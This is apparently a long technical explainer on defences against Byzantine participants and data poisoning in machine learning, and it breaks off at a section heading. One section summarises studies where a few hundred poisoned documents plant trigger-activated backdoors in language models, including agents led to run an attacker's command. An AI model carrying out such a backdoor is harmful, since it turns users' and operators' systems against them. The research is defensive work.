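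When fewer than a third of participants are bad (f < n/3), as most operators would hope, nobody has proved that the gap between Byzantine attacks and data poisoning is more than a constant factor. In a simulation with 15 participants, the Byzantine attack caused more error on new data than the worst data poisoning for every f from 1 to 7. Cryptographic proofs could remove the difference by showing that a participant computed its gradients from data it had committed to in advance, but they would not show that the data were true.

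### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Data poisoning also threatens an operator who trains on a single trusted machine with data from many sources. Bareilles and colleagues argue that robust aggregation matters there too, since the operator can treat each example's gradient as a contribution. Because the operator holds the data, they can also train several models on different parts of it and compare their answers, which a server receiving only gradients cannot do.

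Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a defence with a proof:

1. Assign each training example to one of k parts using only its own content, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. Adding one example then cannot move any other example to a different part.
2. Train a separate model on each part, with fixed random numbers and a fixed order of examples, so that the same data always give the same model.
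3. For each new input, return the answer that receives the most votes.

An inserted or deleted example affects only one part, and so only one vote. Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, with 32 votes for cat, 14 for dog and four for other classes. At worst, one poisoned image turns a vote for cat into a vote for dog, which narrows the lead by two. Nine poisoned images can produce a tie at 23 votes each. Levine and Feizi break ties by class number, and cat comes before dog in CIFAR-10, so the answer is still cat. A tenth image could change it. In general, an answer tolerates

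(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up)/2, rounded down

insertions or deletions, where the runner-up gets an extra vote if it would win a tie. Altering an existing image counts as a deletion and an insertion, so a certificate of nine covers four altered images.

This proof makes no assumptions about the loss, the gradients or how similar the sources are. However, accuracy is lower because each model trains on only a fraction of the data. For CIFAR-10, each of the 50 models trained on about 1,000 of the 50,000 training images and was right only 56% of the time on its own. The table shows the vote's accuracy without poisoning, and how many insertions or deletions it can withstand with at least half of all test images still guaranteed a correct answer.

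| Dataset | Models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | – |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |

Even a unanimous vote of k models tolerates at most k/2 changes, so strong certificates require many models. On an easy task such as MNIST, models can learn from very little data, so the operator can use thousands of them. On CIFAR-10, adding models lowered accuracy and weakened the certificates. The nine tolerated changes are less than 0.02% of the training set.

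The figures are somewhat pessimistic because they allow the attacker a different set of nine changes for each test image, while a real attacker would have to use the same nine for all. If attackers can change only labels, the models can share what they learn from all the unlabelled images, and the results improve greatly. With 1,000 models, this version reached 89.0% on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 false labels.

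Such certificates apply to individual inputs, so they can help against backdoors that a bound on average loss would miss. A certificate for an image with a racing stripe means that no permitted amount of poison could have changed the model's answer to that image. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protection holds as long as the trigger does not already fool a model trained on clean data. Rare inputs may still get weak certificates, since models that have seen few similar examples are likely to disagree.

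Later work improved the certificates without changing the basic trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several models while still limiting its influence. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if its conjecture is right and the separate models use the most data-efficient learning method. A more data-efficient method lets the operator train more models before they become too inaccurate to vote usefully.

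The operator could also assign whole sources, instead of single examples, to parts. Each source could then change only one vote, however much false data it supplied, and the certificate would be stated in terms of bad sources rather than bad examples. But the operator would need to verify each source's identity, or one attacker could pose as many sources.

### Attacks on a single prediction

No vote can protect a prediction when the unaltered data barely favor one answer over another. Suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and must predict the next one. Without an attacker, it is wrong half the time. If an attacker knows the next toss and can alter 1% of the data, a learner that always predicts the more common side is wrong about 98% of the time. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so changing 100 tosses is almost always enough to make the wrong side more common.

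A learner can limit this damage by choosing partly at random when the evidence is close. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proved that the smallest achievable increase in error is then of order √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. η is the fraction of the data that the attacker can alter, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of possible models is. With d = 1 and η = 1%, the increase is about 10 percentage points. If some model in the class fits the clean data perfectly, earlier work gives an increase of only order dη, or about 1 point.

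The coin example also explains the square root. To predict well on clean data, the learner must mostly predict tails when the probability of heads is 0.4 and mostly heads when it is 0.6. That range contains ten steps of 0.02, so the learner's chance of predicting heads must rise by about a tenth over at least one of them. An attacker who can shift the apparent probability by 0.01 either way can exploit that step and add an error on the order of a tenth, which is the square root of 0.01.

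Deep Partition Aggregation is deterministic, so the 98% failure on a fair coin applies to it. Its certificates remain valid because the separate models would split almost evenly, and a close vote has a certificate near zero.

### Knowing where the data came from

In the coin example, the attacker could alter any 1% of the data. Learning is easier if only some sources are corrupt and the trainer knows which source supplied each example. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) studies N sources with m examples each. A fraction α < 1/2 of the sources may be corrupt in any way, and the honest ones all draw from the same distribution.

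Merging all the data before training can be a serious mistake. If a fraction α of the sources is corrupt, then for some distributions, every method that ignores which source each example came from has a more than 1 in 20 chance of an error above α/(8(1 − α)), however much data it has. With four of 20 sources corrupt, that threshold is about 3%, even though some model could perform the task perfectly.

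One method compares the sources before combining their data. For each pair of datasets, it finds the model whose average error differs most between them. A source counts as trusted if this difference is small for at least half of the other sources, and the method then trains on all the trusted data. Since most sources are honest, a trusted source must resemble at least one honest source. A corrupt source can therefore count as trusted only if its data would do little harm.

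If all honest sources have enough data, they closely resemble one another, so the attackers' room shrinks as m grows. The resulting error above the best possible model is, in typical cases, at most of order

1/√((1 − α)Nm) + α/√m

ignoring logarithmic factors. With 20 sources, four of them corrupt, and 10,000 examples each, this is 0.0025 + 0.002 = 0.0045. A single honest source that used only its own data would have 1/√m = 0.01. Honest participants can therefore gain from sharing data even when some of the others are hostile.

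Adding data to each source helps more than adding sources. With 100 times as much data per source, the bound falls from 0.0045 to 0.00045. With 100 times as many sources and the same share corrupt, it falls only to about 0.0023, and more sources can never bring it below 0.002. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that some such limit is unavoidable, because for a fixed m the error can stay above α/(8m) no matter how many sources there are.

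The result is mainly about information and ignores how much computation the method needs. For neural networks, nobody knows an efficient way to find the worst-case model in the comparison step. The result also assumes that honest sources have no lasting differences. The four hospitals with elderly patients would fail the test, and more data would only make their exclusion more certain.

### Poisoned documents in language models

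Language models learn much of what they know from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. Most researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. Larger models seemed safer because that share would be an enormous amount of text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found otherwise. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all of the largest, were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The rest were smaller models trained on half or double that amount per parameter. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents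 to the training text, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The models still wrote normally when the trigger phrase was absent. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Similarly, when the team fine-tuned finished models, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

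The attackers also didn't need poisoned examples to make up most of any batch. Models needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch, perhaps because learning the backdoor takes a minimum number of separate updates. An attacker may therefore do better by spreading poisoned documents thinly across the training data than by grouping them together.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour and easy to notice. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, but in one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

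In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous behaviour survives later training on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. With a trigger that can occur naturally in users' requests, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The agents almost never produced the command on ordinary prompts, and the poison did not reduce their general abilities.

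A share of 0.1% is far more than 250 documents, but it may be achievable. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset, through Wikipedia alone. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison from 0.1% to 2,500 documents, the attack's success rate with a rarer trigger fell from 20.0% of prompts to 1.4%, though the second figure comes from a single training run.

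These results do not confirm that a near-constant number of poisoned samples is enough for complex behaviour. All three models trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number from that of the share. It does suggest that larger models retain backdoors better. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) proposes that the way poisoning scales depends on the training regime, in which case no single rule would cover all cases.

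### Shares and numbers

Guarantees for robust training usually state the largest share of bad contributions, f/n, that a method tolerates. The attack with 250 documents is negligible by that standard. If all documents were equally long, the largest model's training text would contain about 155 million of them, so f/n would be less than two in a million, far below any reasonable breakdown point.

The attack is consistent with the theorems, because bounds on average loss do not rule out backdoors. Among models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the share of poison was about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. A bound proportional to f/n would shrink by the same factor, but the attack worked equally well on both models. A larger dataset therefore improves the guarantee without making this kind of backdoor harder to plant. It may even help the attacker, since there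 are more places to hide 250 documents.

Removing poisoned documents beforehand runs into the same arithmetic. A filter that catches 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents leaves 250.

Partition-and-vote certificates are already stated in numbers of examples rather than shares of the training data, which makes them suited to this threat. But tolerating 250 inserted documents would take at least 500 models that all agreed. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 500 models would give each 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, while the full dataset is enough for one with 13 billion.

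## Which assumptions remain, and what if they fail?

A tolerated share such as f/n < 1/2 is useful only if somebody can count the participants. An operator who has contracts with 20 hospitals can count them, but one who trains on data from anyone with an account can count only accounts, and one person can open thousands.

### One attacker, many identities

Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied whether a computer can tell, without help from a central authority, that two remote identities belong to different owners. The only direct evidence is that the two identities completed tasks that one owner could not have done alone. For example, the computer can send each identity a different puzzle and set a short deadline. Each puzzle takes many attempts to solve but only one calculation to check.

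Douceur proved that such tests have strict limits. An attacker whose machine is 100 times as powerful as the weakest honest one can solve 100 puzzles in time and pass as 100 participants. If the computer tests identities one after another, an attacker can create as many as it likes by reusing the same machine for each test. Vouching has a similar weakness. If a newcomer needs q accepted participants to vouch for it, q attackers can bring in any number of false identities.

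If each attacker can present g identities, a system that tolerates a share φ of bad identities tolerates only a share of about φ/g of attackers. For example, a rule that withstands 20% Byzantine participants withstands only about 2% attackers if each passes as ten participants. Douceur concluded that large open systems need some authority to certify identities, even if it is only the organisation that allocates internet addresses. Even a system that trusts no participant must therefore trust whoever admits them, which for the 20 hospitals is whoever signs the contracts.

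### Guessing f too low or too high

Even when all identities are genuine, the operator has to guess how many are bad, and a guess that is too low can make the result useless. Suppose 16 honest hospitals report 10 days and four attackers report a million. The trimmed mean with f = 4 returns 10. With f = 3, one false report remains after trimming, and the result is more than 71,000 days.

A high guess costs accuracy. Zeno, a training method that ranks updates by how useful they seem, averages all but the b lowest, where b is the operator's guess at f. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, proved an error bound that multiplies the variance of honest gradients by

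(b − f + 1)(n − f)/(n − b)²

With 20 participants and four attackers, this factor is 0.06 for b = 4, 0.56 for b = 8 and 2.25 for b = 12. The bound rises quickly but stays finite, so an operator who is unsure should guess high. However, a high guess also lets robust rules ignore larger honest minorities.

### Attackers in the majority by chance

A guess can be right for the whole pool and wrong for a single round if the server contacts only a random sample of participants each time, as is usual in federated learning. Suppose it contacts five of the 20 hospitals per round, and four of the 20 are attackers. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the probability that attackers make up most of the sample is

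[C(4, 3) · C(16, 2) + C(4, 4) · C(16, 1)] / C(20, 5) = (480 + 16)/15,504 = 3.2%

A round in which most of the contacted hospitals are attackers is more likely than not to occur within the first 22, and 500 rounds include 16 of them on average. In each one, the attackers can steer the update wherever they like, whichever robust rule the server uses. If the server contacts nine hospitals per round instead, four attackers can never be in the majority.

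For large pools, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derived a sample size that avoids a hostile majority in all T rounds with probability at least p:

2 · ln(4T/(1 − p)) / ln(1/(4a(1 − a))) + 2

Here a = f/n is the attackers' share of the pool, and the server rounds the fraction up. For 500 rounds and p = 99%, it needs 26 participants per round if a is 10%, 57 if a is 20% and about 600 if a is 40%. The formula does not depend on the pool's size, so at a = 20%, 57 participants are enough for a pool of a thousand or a hundred million. The length of training has little effect, since tripling the number of rounds raises the requirement at a = 10% only from 26 to 29.

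A sample of the minimum size is safe but gives a weak guarantee. With 26 participants per round, the rule has to tolerate 11 Byzantine ones, or 42%, although only 10% of the pool is Byzantine. Larger samples resemble the pool more closely, but above a certain size, a further increase reduces the lasting error by at most a constant factor. With 1,000 participants, 20% of them Byzantine, that size is just under 200 per round. The formula is also conservative. In an experiment with 150 participants, 30 of them Byzantine, a model for recognising handwritten characters failed to train when the server sampled fewer than 30 per round, about half the 57 that the theory requires.

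Sampling also makes momentum less useful, because a phone that the server contacts only a few times has few past gradients to average. Participants can instead take K training steps on their own data before reporting, which reduces the lasting noise term from order κσ² to κσ²/K if the steps are small. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, raising K from 5 to 35 made models more accurate under the stronger attacks.

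Malinovskii's proof for clipped gradient differences covers rounds with a hostile majority, but Allouah and colleagues object that it relies on occasional rounds with full participation. If one round in 100 has full participation, the lasting error is of order 100G² instead of G².

### A short list instead of one answer

If attackers outnumber honest participants in the whole pool, no method can be sure of finding the right answer, but some may be able to narrow the choice. If two honest thermometers read 7 and 9 and two colluding ones both read −20, the server could return two estimates, 8 and −20, one of which must be right. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies this kind of guarantee, known as list-decodable learning. An efficient algorithm returns at most m answers, and at least one of them is within an error ε of the truth.

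The list can be short because each convincing alternative requires many attackers. If only six of 20 hospitals are honest, the other 14 can form at most two separate groups of six. Attackers outside these groups either stay close to the honest data, where they do little harm, or differ enough that the algorithm can separate them.

Charikar and colleagues proved a version of this for estimating a mean in many dimensions. Suppose a share α of the data is genuine, and the variance of the genuine data in any direction is at most σ². Then one of the answers on the list has an error of order σ/√α, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1% genuine data, that is about 10σ, regardless of the number of dimensions. The theory extends to training with convex losses, but not to neural networks.

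Somebody still has to choose the right answer from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect on the order of log m verified examples to be enough to choose among m answers, so even a long list would require little checking. In their other model, semi-verified learning, the learner has a few verified examples from the start.

### A small trusted dataset

FLTrust and Zeno use trusted data in every round of training. In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server collects a small clean dataset, typically about 100 examples, and computes its own update g₀ from it. Each participant's update gets a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between that update and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales all updates to the length of g₀ and averages them, weighted by their scores.

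Suppose g₀ = (1, 0) and three participants send (4, 3), (3, −4) and (−100, 0). Their scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. After rescaling, the first two updates become (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), and the weighted average is (0.71, 0). A thousand more participants sending (−100, 0) would not change this result, so the method does not need an honest majority.

In one MNIST experiment, 60% of the participants colluded in an attack designed against FLTrust. The model trained with FLTrust had an error rate of 4%, the same as with plain averaging and no attackers. An attack designed against Krum raised Krum's error rate from 10% to 90%.

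The theorem behind FLTrust allows any number of attackers, but it assumes a strongly convex loss and trusted data from the same distribution as everyone else's. Its error bound also grows with the square root of the ratio of model parameters to trusted examples. For a model with 400,000 parameters, 100 examples would give a factor of about 63. The case for using FLTrust with neural networks therefore rests on experiments.

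Zeno tries each update out on a few examples, which the server draws only after all updates have arrived, so that attackers cannot prepare for them. The score of an update u is

L(θ) − L(θ − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

where L is the loss on those examples and ρ sets a penalty for long updates. Xie and colleagues used just four images per round for this test. One honest participant is enough, provided that the operator's guess b is not below f.

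With both methods, the server no longer depends on a majority of strangers, but it depends completely on one dataset and the people who collected and labelled it. An attacker who corrupts those 100 examples can corrupt every score. Uncorrupted data can also mislead. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its keyboard app to create a trusted dataset for next-word prediction, and employees may not write like everyone else. A hospital with unusual patients would get low scores if the trusted data included no such patients. FLTrust and Zeno are practical where clean data exists, but they do not achieve Guerraoui's aim of learning without trusting any individual source.

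### A cap on each participant's influence

A server can also limit how far any one participant can move the result, which requires neither trusted data nor an estimate of f. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea for online platforms, where each person scores only a few of a huge number of items. If no honest voter has scored an item, a single attacker determines both its mean and its median. The paper therefore requires that removing any one voter changes each item's score by at most L. F attackers can then move a score by at most F · L, even if nobody else has voted.

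One rule with this property is a modified median, the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θᵢ|, summing over the scores θᵢ that voters gave

The first term pulls z towards 0 with a force of z/L, and each voter pulls it towards their score with a force of 1. With L = 1, a lone attacker who votes 1,000 can raise an item's score only to 1, and ten such attackers can raise it to 10. If 100 honest voters have already given the item a 5, the same ten attackers cannot move its score.

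The cap also limits honest voters. If three people all give a new item a 5, they can raise its score only to 3. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no rule with such a cap can always recover the preferences of a majority of active voters. In model training, centred clipping sets a similar limit of τ/n per round, but attackers can use the full limit again in every round.

Tournesol, a platform whose users compare YouTube videos to decide which should be recommended more widely, has capped each account's influence on video scores since September 2023. Somebody could get around this cap by opening many accounts, so the platform also has to decide how much to trust each one. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes how it does this. Accounts get full trust if their email address comes from a domain where nobody can easily open many addresses, such as the World Health Organization's.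 Users can also vouch for one another, but all of one user's vouches together can add at most four times that user's own trust to the system.

Untrusted accounts still have some influence. If the trust scores of the people who compared a video publicly total 50, completely untrusted accounts can add at most 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 7 to the voting weight, however many there are. Tournesol has a working defence against false identities, but it relies on the kind of authority that Douceur thought necessary, in this case the organisations that hand out the email addresses.

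### The argument that large models cannot be secure

Language models learn from text that almost anyone can write, so they face all of these problems at once. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, argue that such models cannot be both highly accurate and secure, and that better engineering will not change this. Guerraoui is one of the co-authors. Their argument has three premises:

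1. **Unverified users supply the data.** All existing books contain about 10¹³ words, while a billion people typing 300 words a day would produce about 10¹⁵ in a decade. Social media conversations made up 50% of the training data for PaLM, a Google language model, and Wikipedia made up 4%.
2. **High accuracy requires very many parameters**, because large models do best when they memorise their training data.
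3. **Honest users differ.** Asked to complete a sentence about the greatest tennis player of all time, some people would write Roger Federer and others Serena Williams.

The next step connects training to estimating an average. As with the thermometers, the best model under a squared loss is the mean of the users' data. A method that could solve every learning problem securely would therefore also have to estimate means securely, and that has known limits. If the vectors that summarise honest users' data can have any length up to Δ, no method can guarantee a squared error smaller than

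(f/(n − f))² · Δ²

The proof uses two indistinguishable cases, like the earlier example with 16 zeros and four ones. If each of the d parameters can vary by about 1, then Δ² is about d. If one user in 1,000 is malicious and there are 10¹² parameters, the squared error can be as large as a million.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that training can be made secure when users are similar, provided that a majority are honest and each supplies enough data from the same distribution. This agrees with the floor of order (f/n)G², which disappears when honest participants do not differ. But they consider such similarity unrealistic for language. They also doubt that an honest majority would be enough, because generative AI makes fake accounts easier to run and because real people also write hate speech and misinformation, so a model that matched the honest average perfectly could still be harmful.

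The numerical bound is less alarming than it looks, because a squared error of a million spread over 10¹² parameters is a typical error of 0.001 in each, and the parameters vary by about 1. Relative to Δ, the error is about f/n however many parameters there are. Many changes of this size would barely affect a model's answers, but others could ruin it, as the small coordinated shifts in *A Little Is Enough* did. A bound on the error in the parameters therefore does not by itself show whether a model is safe.

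The step from means to language models also has a gap. The proof shows that no method is secure for every learning problem, but predicting text is one particular problem and may be easier than the worst case. For example, a language model does not have to choose between Federer and Williams, because it can learn that both answers are common.

Developers can also change the premises by selecting their sources and by correcting a model's behaviour in later training. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that using only high-quality data would greatly reduce performance. Whether it would depends on how much good text developers can find and how well they can filter the rest. They argue more convincingly that later training guarantees little, since a model may behave well in most situations and badly after an unexpected prompt. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, for example, backdoors survived clean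 training.

### Why more parameters can help attackers

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, gives the second premise a more exact form for two simple kinds of model, linear and logistic regression. A model with D parameters learns from H honest examples and P poisoned ones. The server treats each example's gradient as a separate contribution and combines them with the geometric median or a clipped mean. If

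D ≥ 169 · H²/P²

then attackers can almost always choose their examples so that training, once it reaches a model of their choice, stays there. With one poisoned example for every 100 honest ones, this applies from about 1.7 million parameters.

This is because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Each honest gradient depends on a random input, so only about 1/√D of its length points in the useful direction, and the rest largely cancels out. Attackers can coordinate their examples so that nothing cancels. If every gradient counts equally, the combined pull of the honest gradients is at most about 13H/√D, while that of the poisoned ones can reach P. The attackers therefore win when P ≥ 13H/√D, and squaring this gives the formula.

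The proof assumes that honest inputs are equally likely to point in every direction and that H is at least 6,272 · D · ln D. For 1.7 million parameters, that is about 150 billion honest examples. With fewer, the proof holds only if a larger share of the examples is poisoned.

Hoang leaves open whether other aggregation rules have the same weakness. Spectral filters should avoid it in at least one case, linear regression with exact labels and independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance. In that case, the total variance of honest gradients is D + 1 times the squared length of their mean, but the largest variance in any single direction is only twice that squared length. A filter with κ below ½ therefore cannot return zero at a wrong model, given enough honest data. CAF meets this condition at 1% corruption, where its κ is about 0.06. The theorem is therefore a reason for caution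 about rules that measure only overall distance, but it does not show that every defence fails in high dimensions.

Hoang's experiments used the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which the theorem does not cover. With 5,000 honest synthetic examples, adding parameters first reduced the error, then increased it until the model was worse than one that had learned nothing. Two poisoned examples among 5,002 seriously damaged linear regression with the trimmed mean. The best model size shrank as the amount of poison increased.

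Linear classifiers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST showed the same pattern with at most 1% poison. In these image tests, though, the attackers sent malicious gradients directly, and real images might not be able to produce them.

On this evidence, Hoang suggests keeping models below billions of parameters in highly adversarial settings such as language processing, but calls the results far from conclusive. The arguments about neural networks are informal, and Hoang expects problems in these networks to begin at larger sizes than the formula gives. Hoang also conjectures that grouping examples by source would raise the threshold to order N · H²/P², where N is the number of examples from each honest source and H and P now count sources. Sources with 10,000 examples each would then allow models about 10,000 times larger.

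### Two answers from one author

Guerraoui co-wrote a paper arguing that large models cannot be both secure and highly accurate, yet he says in EPFL's article that trustworthy AI is possible without trusting any individual data source. These claims are compatible because they concern different goals. Robust training can keep the error below a bound whatever a minority of attackers sends, but it cannot make the error arbitrarily small while honest participants' data differ. The bound may be small enough to be useful for hospitals that treat similar patients and record the same measurements, but perhaps not for a model that learns from the opinions of everyone online.

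Guerraoui's positive answer also assumes that most data is good. In their 2022 paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues doubt that this is true of the open internet. The two sources differ less in their practical advice. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call for a moratorium on deploying large models prematurely. In EPFL's article, Guerraoui worries that it may take some big accidents before the public and policymakers understand that existing AI should not be used for medicine or transport.

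## Can the server be distrusted too?

Almost every guarantee so far assumes a reliable server. A Byzantine server could discard all the contributions and send out any model, and no aggregation rule would help, because the server itself runs the rule. Even an honest operator has a lot of power, because the operator also chooses the training objective, the model's design and the aggregation rule, as Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) point out in *GISKARD*.

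Some systems have no suitable server. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, mention the internet of things and autonomous systems as examples, and volunteer training networks may have nobody whom all the volunteers trust. The two alternatives are to use several servers, so that the others can outvote a bad one, or to let participants exchange models directly.

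### Several servers

Such a vote works only if every copy of the server receives the same gradients, but a Byzantine participant can send each copy something different. In the five-number example, suppose each copy uses the trimmed mean with f = 1, and the Byzantine participant sends 10 to the first copy, −10 to the second and 1.05 to the third. The copies output 1.1, 0.97 and 1.05. All three are honest, but no two agree, so a majority vote has no winner.

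The copies therefore need a way to stay close together without being identical. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method, ByzSGD, that tolerates Byzantine behaviour in up to a third of the server copies and up to a third of the participants. As with participants, a shared bug or a single dishonest owner could still affect all the copies at once.

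### No server at all

El-Mhamdi and his co-authors removed the server and reduced the learning problem to a simpler one, averaging agreement. In this problem, honest participants start with different vectors and exchange messages until their vectors are almost the same and close to the original honest average. The method may move that average by at most C times the largest initial distance between two honest vectors. The researchers proved that any method for averaging agreement yields a method for learning with the same constant C, and the reverse is also true, apart from an arbitrarily small loss.

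Each training round then has four steps:

1. Every participant computes a gradient on its own data.
2. The participants run averaging agreement on the gradients.
3. Each participant updates its own copy of the model.
4. The participants run averaging agreement again, this time on the models, to stop the copies from drifting apart.

The paper gives two ways to reach averaging agreement. One combines the trimmed mean with reliable broadcast, a protocol that prevents a participant from telling different things to different listeners. The other uses minimum-diameter averaging. The number of participants they need depends on whether messages arrive within a known time:

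| Method | Unlimited delays | Known time limit | Largest f for n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean with reliable broadcast | n ≥ 3f + 1 | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 6 or 9 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | n ≥ 6f + 1 | n ≥ 4f + 1 | 3 or 4 |

When messages can be delayed, nobody can tell a slow participant from a silent one. If seven of 20 participants may be Byzantine, an honest participant can wait for only 13 messages, since the other seven may never come. But those seven may be honest and slow, in which case seven of the 13 messages, a majority, are Byzantine. El-Mhamdi and his co-authors proved that with unlimited delays, no method works if at least a third of the participants may be Byzantine (n ≤ 3f, where n is the number of participants and f the number that may be Byzantine).

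The trimmed mean with reliable broadcast tolerates more attackers than minimum-diameter averaging, but it has a weaker error guarantee and sends many more messages. In tests with ten machines and f = 1, minimum-diameter averaging made training at most 1.7 times slower than plain peer-to-peer averaging when participants had similar data, and almost three times that when their data differed. The trimmed mean with reliable broadcast made training more than ten times slower.

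### One round between neighbours

These methods require every participant to communicate with every other. In many networks, participants can reach only a few neighbours, so they use gossip averaging instead, in which each participant repeatedly moves its model towards its neighbours' models. A single Byzantine neighbour can control this average, just as a single Byzantine participant can control a server's average.

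He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, adapt centred clipping to this setting. Each participant uses its own model as the reference point. It first takes a training step with momentum and sends the resulting model xᵢ to its neighbours. It then measures how far each neighbour's model xⱼ is from its own, shortens any difference longer than a limit τ, and moves by the weighted sum:

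xᵢ(new) = xᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ · (xⱼ − xᵢ) · min(1, τ/‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖), summing over the neighbours j

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that participant i gives to neighbour j. Suppose the participants in the five-number example can all communicate with each other, every weight is 1/5, and τ = 0.5. The table shows the honest models after one round under each of two attacks.

| Model before | Attacker sends 10 to everyone | Attacker sends −10 to the lower two and 10 to the upper two |
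|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| 1.0 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| 1.1 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 1.2 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

The first attack moves the honest average from 1.025 to 1.125, but the gap between the lowest and highest model shrinks from 0.4 to 0.08. The second attack leaves the average unchanged and keeps the gap at 0.28. An attacker could not keep the models apart if an honest server gave everyone the same one. Without a server, attackers can do harm this way as well as by shifting the average.

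The proof for ClippedGossip assumes a value of τ that depends on which neighbours are honest, and nobody knows that. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) replaces this value with a limit that participants can calculate. If at most b neighbours are Byzantine and all weights are equal, each participant sets the limit to the 2b-th largest difference. For the participant with model 1.0, the differences are 9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so with b = 1 the limit is 0.2, and the neighbour that sent 10 has no more influence than an honest one. Another version drops the b neighbours whose models differ most from the participant's own.

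### An island hospital

In such a network, the total number of Byzantine participants is a poor measure of the danger. Suppose 17 mainland hospitals can all communicate with one another and agree on a recovery time of 10 days. An 18th honest hospital, on an island, is linked only to one of them and to two attackers. Only 10% of the 20 participants are Byzantine, but they make up two of the island hospital's three neighbours.

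The island hospital also starts at 10 days and uses clipped gossip with weights of ¼ and τ = 1. Each round, both attackers send it a value one day above its current model. Together they pull it up by half a day, while its honest neighbour can pull it back by at most a quarter of a day. If the mainland stays at 10 days, the island's model passes 11 days in the third round and then rises by a quarter of a day per round, reaching about 35 days after 100 rounds. If the island were also linked to a second mainland hospital, the same attack could not push its model past 11 days.

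He and his co-authors therefore replace f with two other quantities. The first, δ, is the largest share of any honest participant's weights that belongs to Byzantine neighbours. The second, γ, measures how well the honest participants are connected once the Byzantine ones are removed. It is 0 if they fall into separate groups and 1 if they can all communicate directly. He and colleagues proved that training works if δ is at most of order γ², and that the lasting squared gradient is then of order

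δ · G²/γ²

Poor connections can therefore greatly magnify the effect of a few attackers. In one of their networks, two tightly connected groups share a single link, and γ is 0.0154. Adding a second link at random raises γ to 0.0286 and cuts the factor 1/γ² by more than two-thirds, so they recommend adding random links.

They also proved that no method can handle every network of this kind. Suppose everyone in group A holds 0, and A has one link to group B and one to an attacker who pretends to be another such group. The honest average is 0 if B holds 0 and the attacker claims 1, but 0.5 if B holds 1 and the attacker claims 0. Group A sees one neighbouring group with 0 and one with 1 in both cases, so its answer must be off by at least 0.25 in one of them, however large the groups are.

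### How many bad neighbours a network can tolerate

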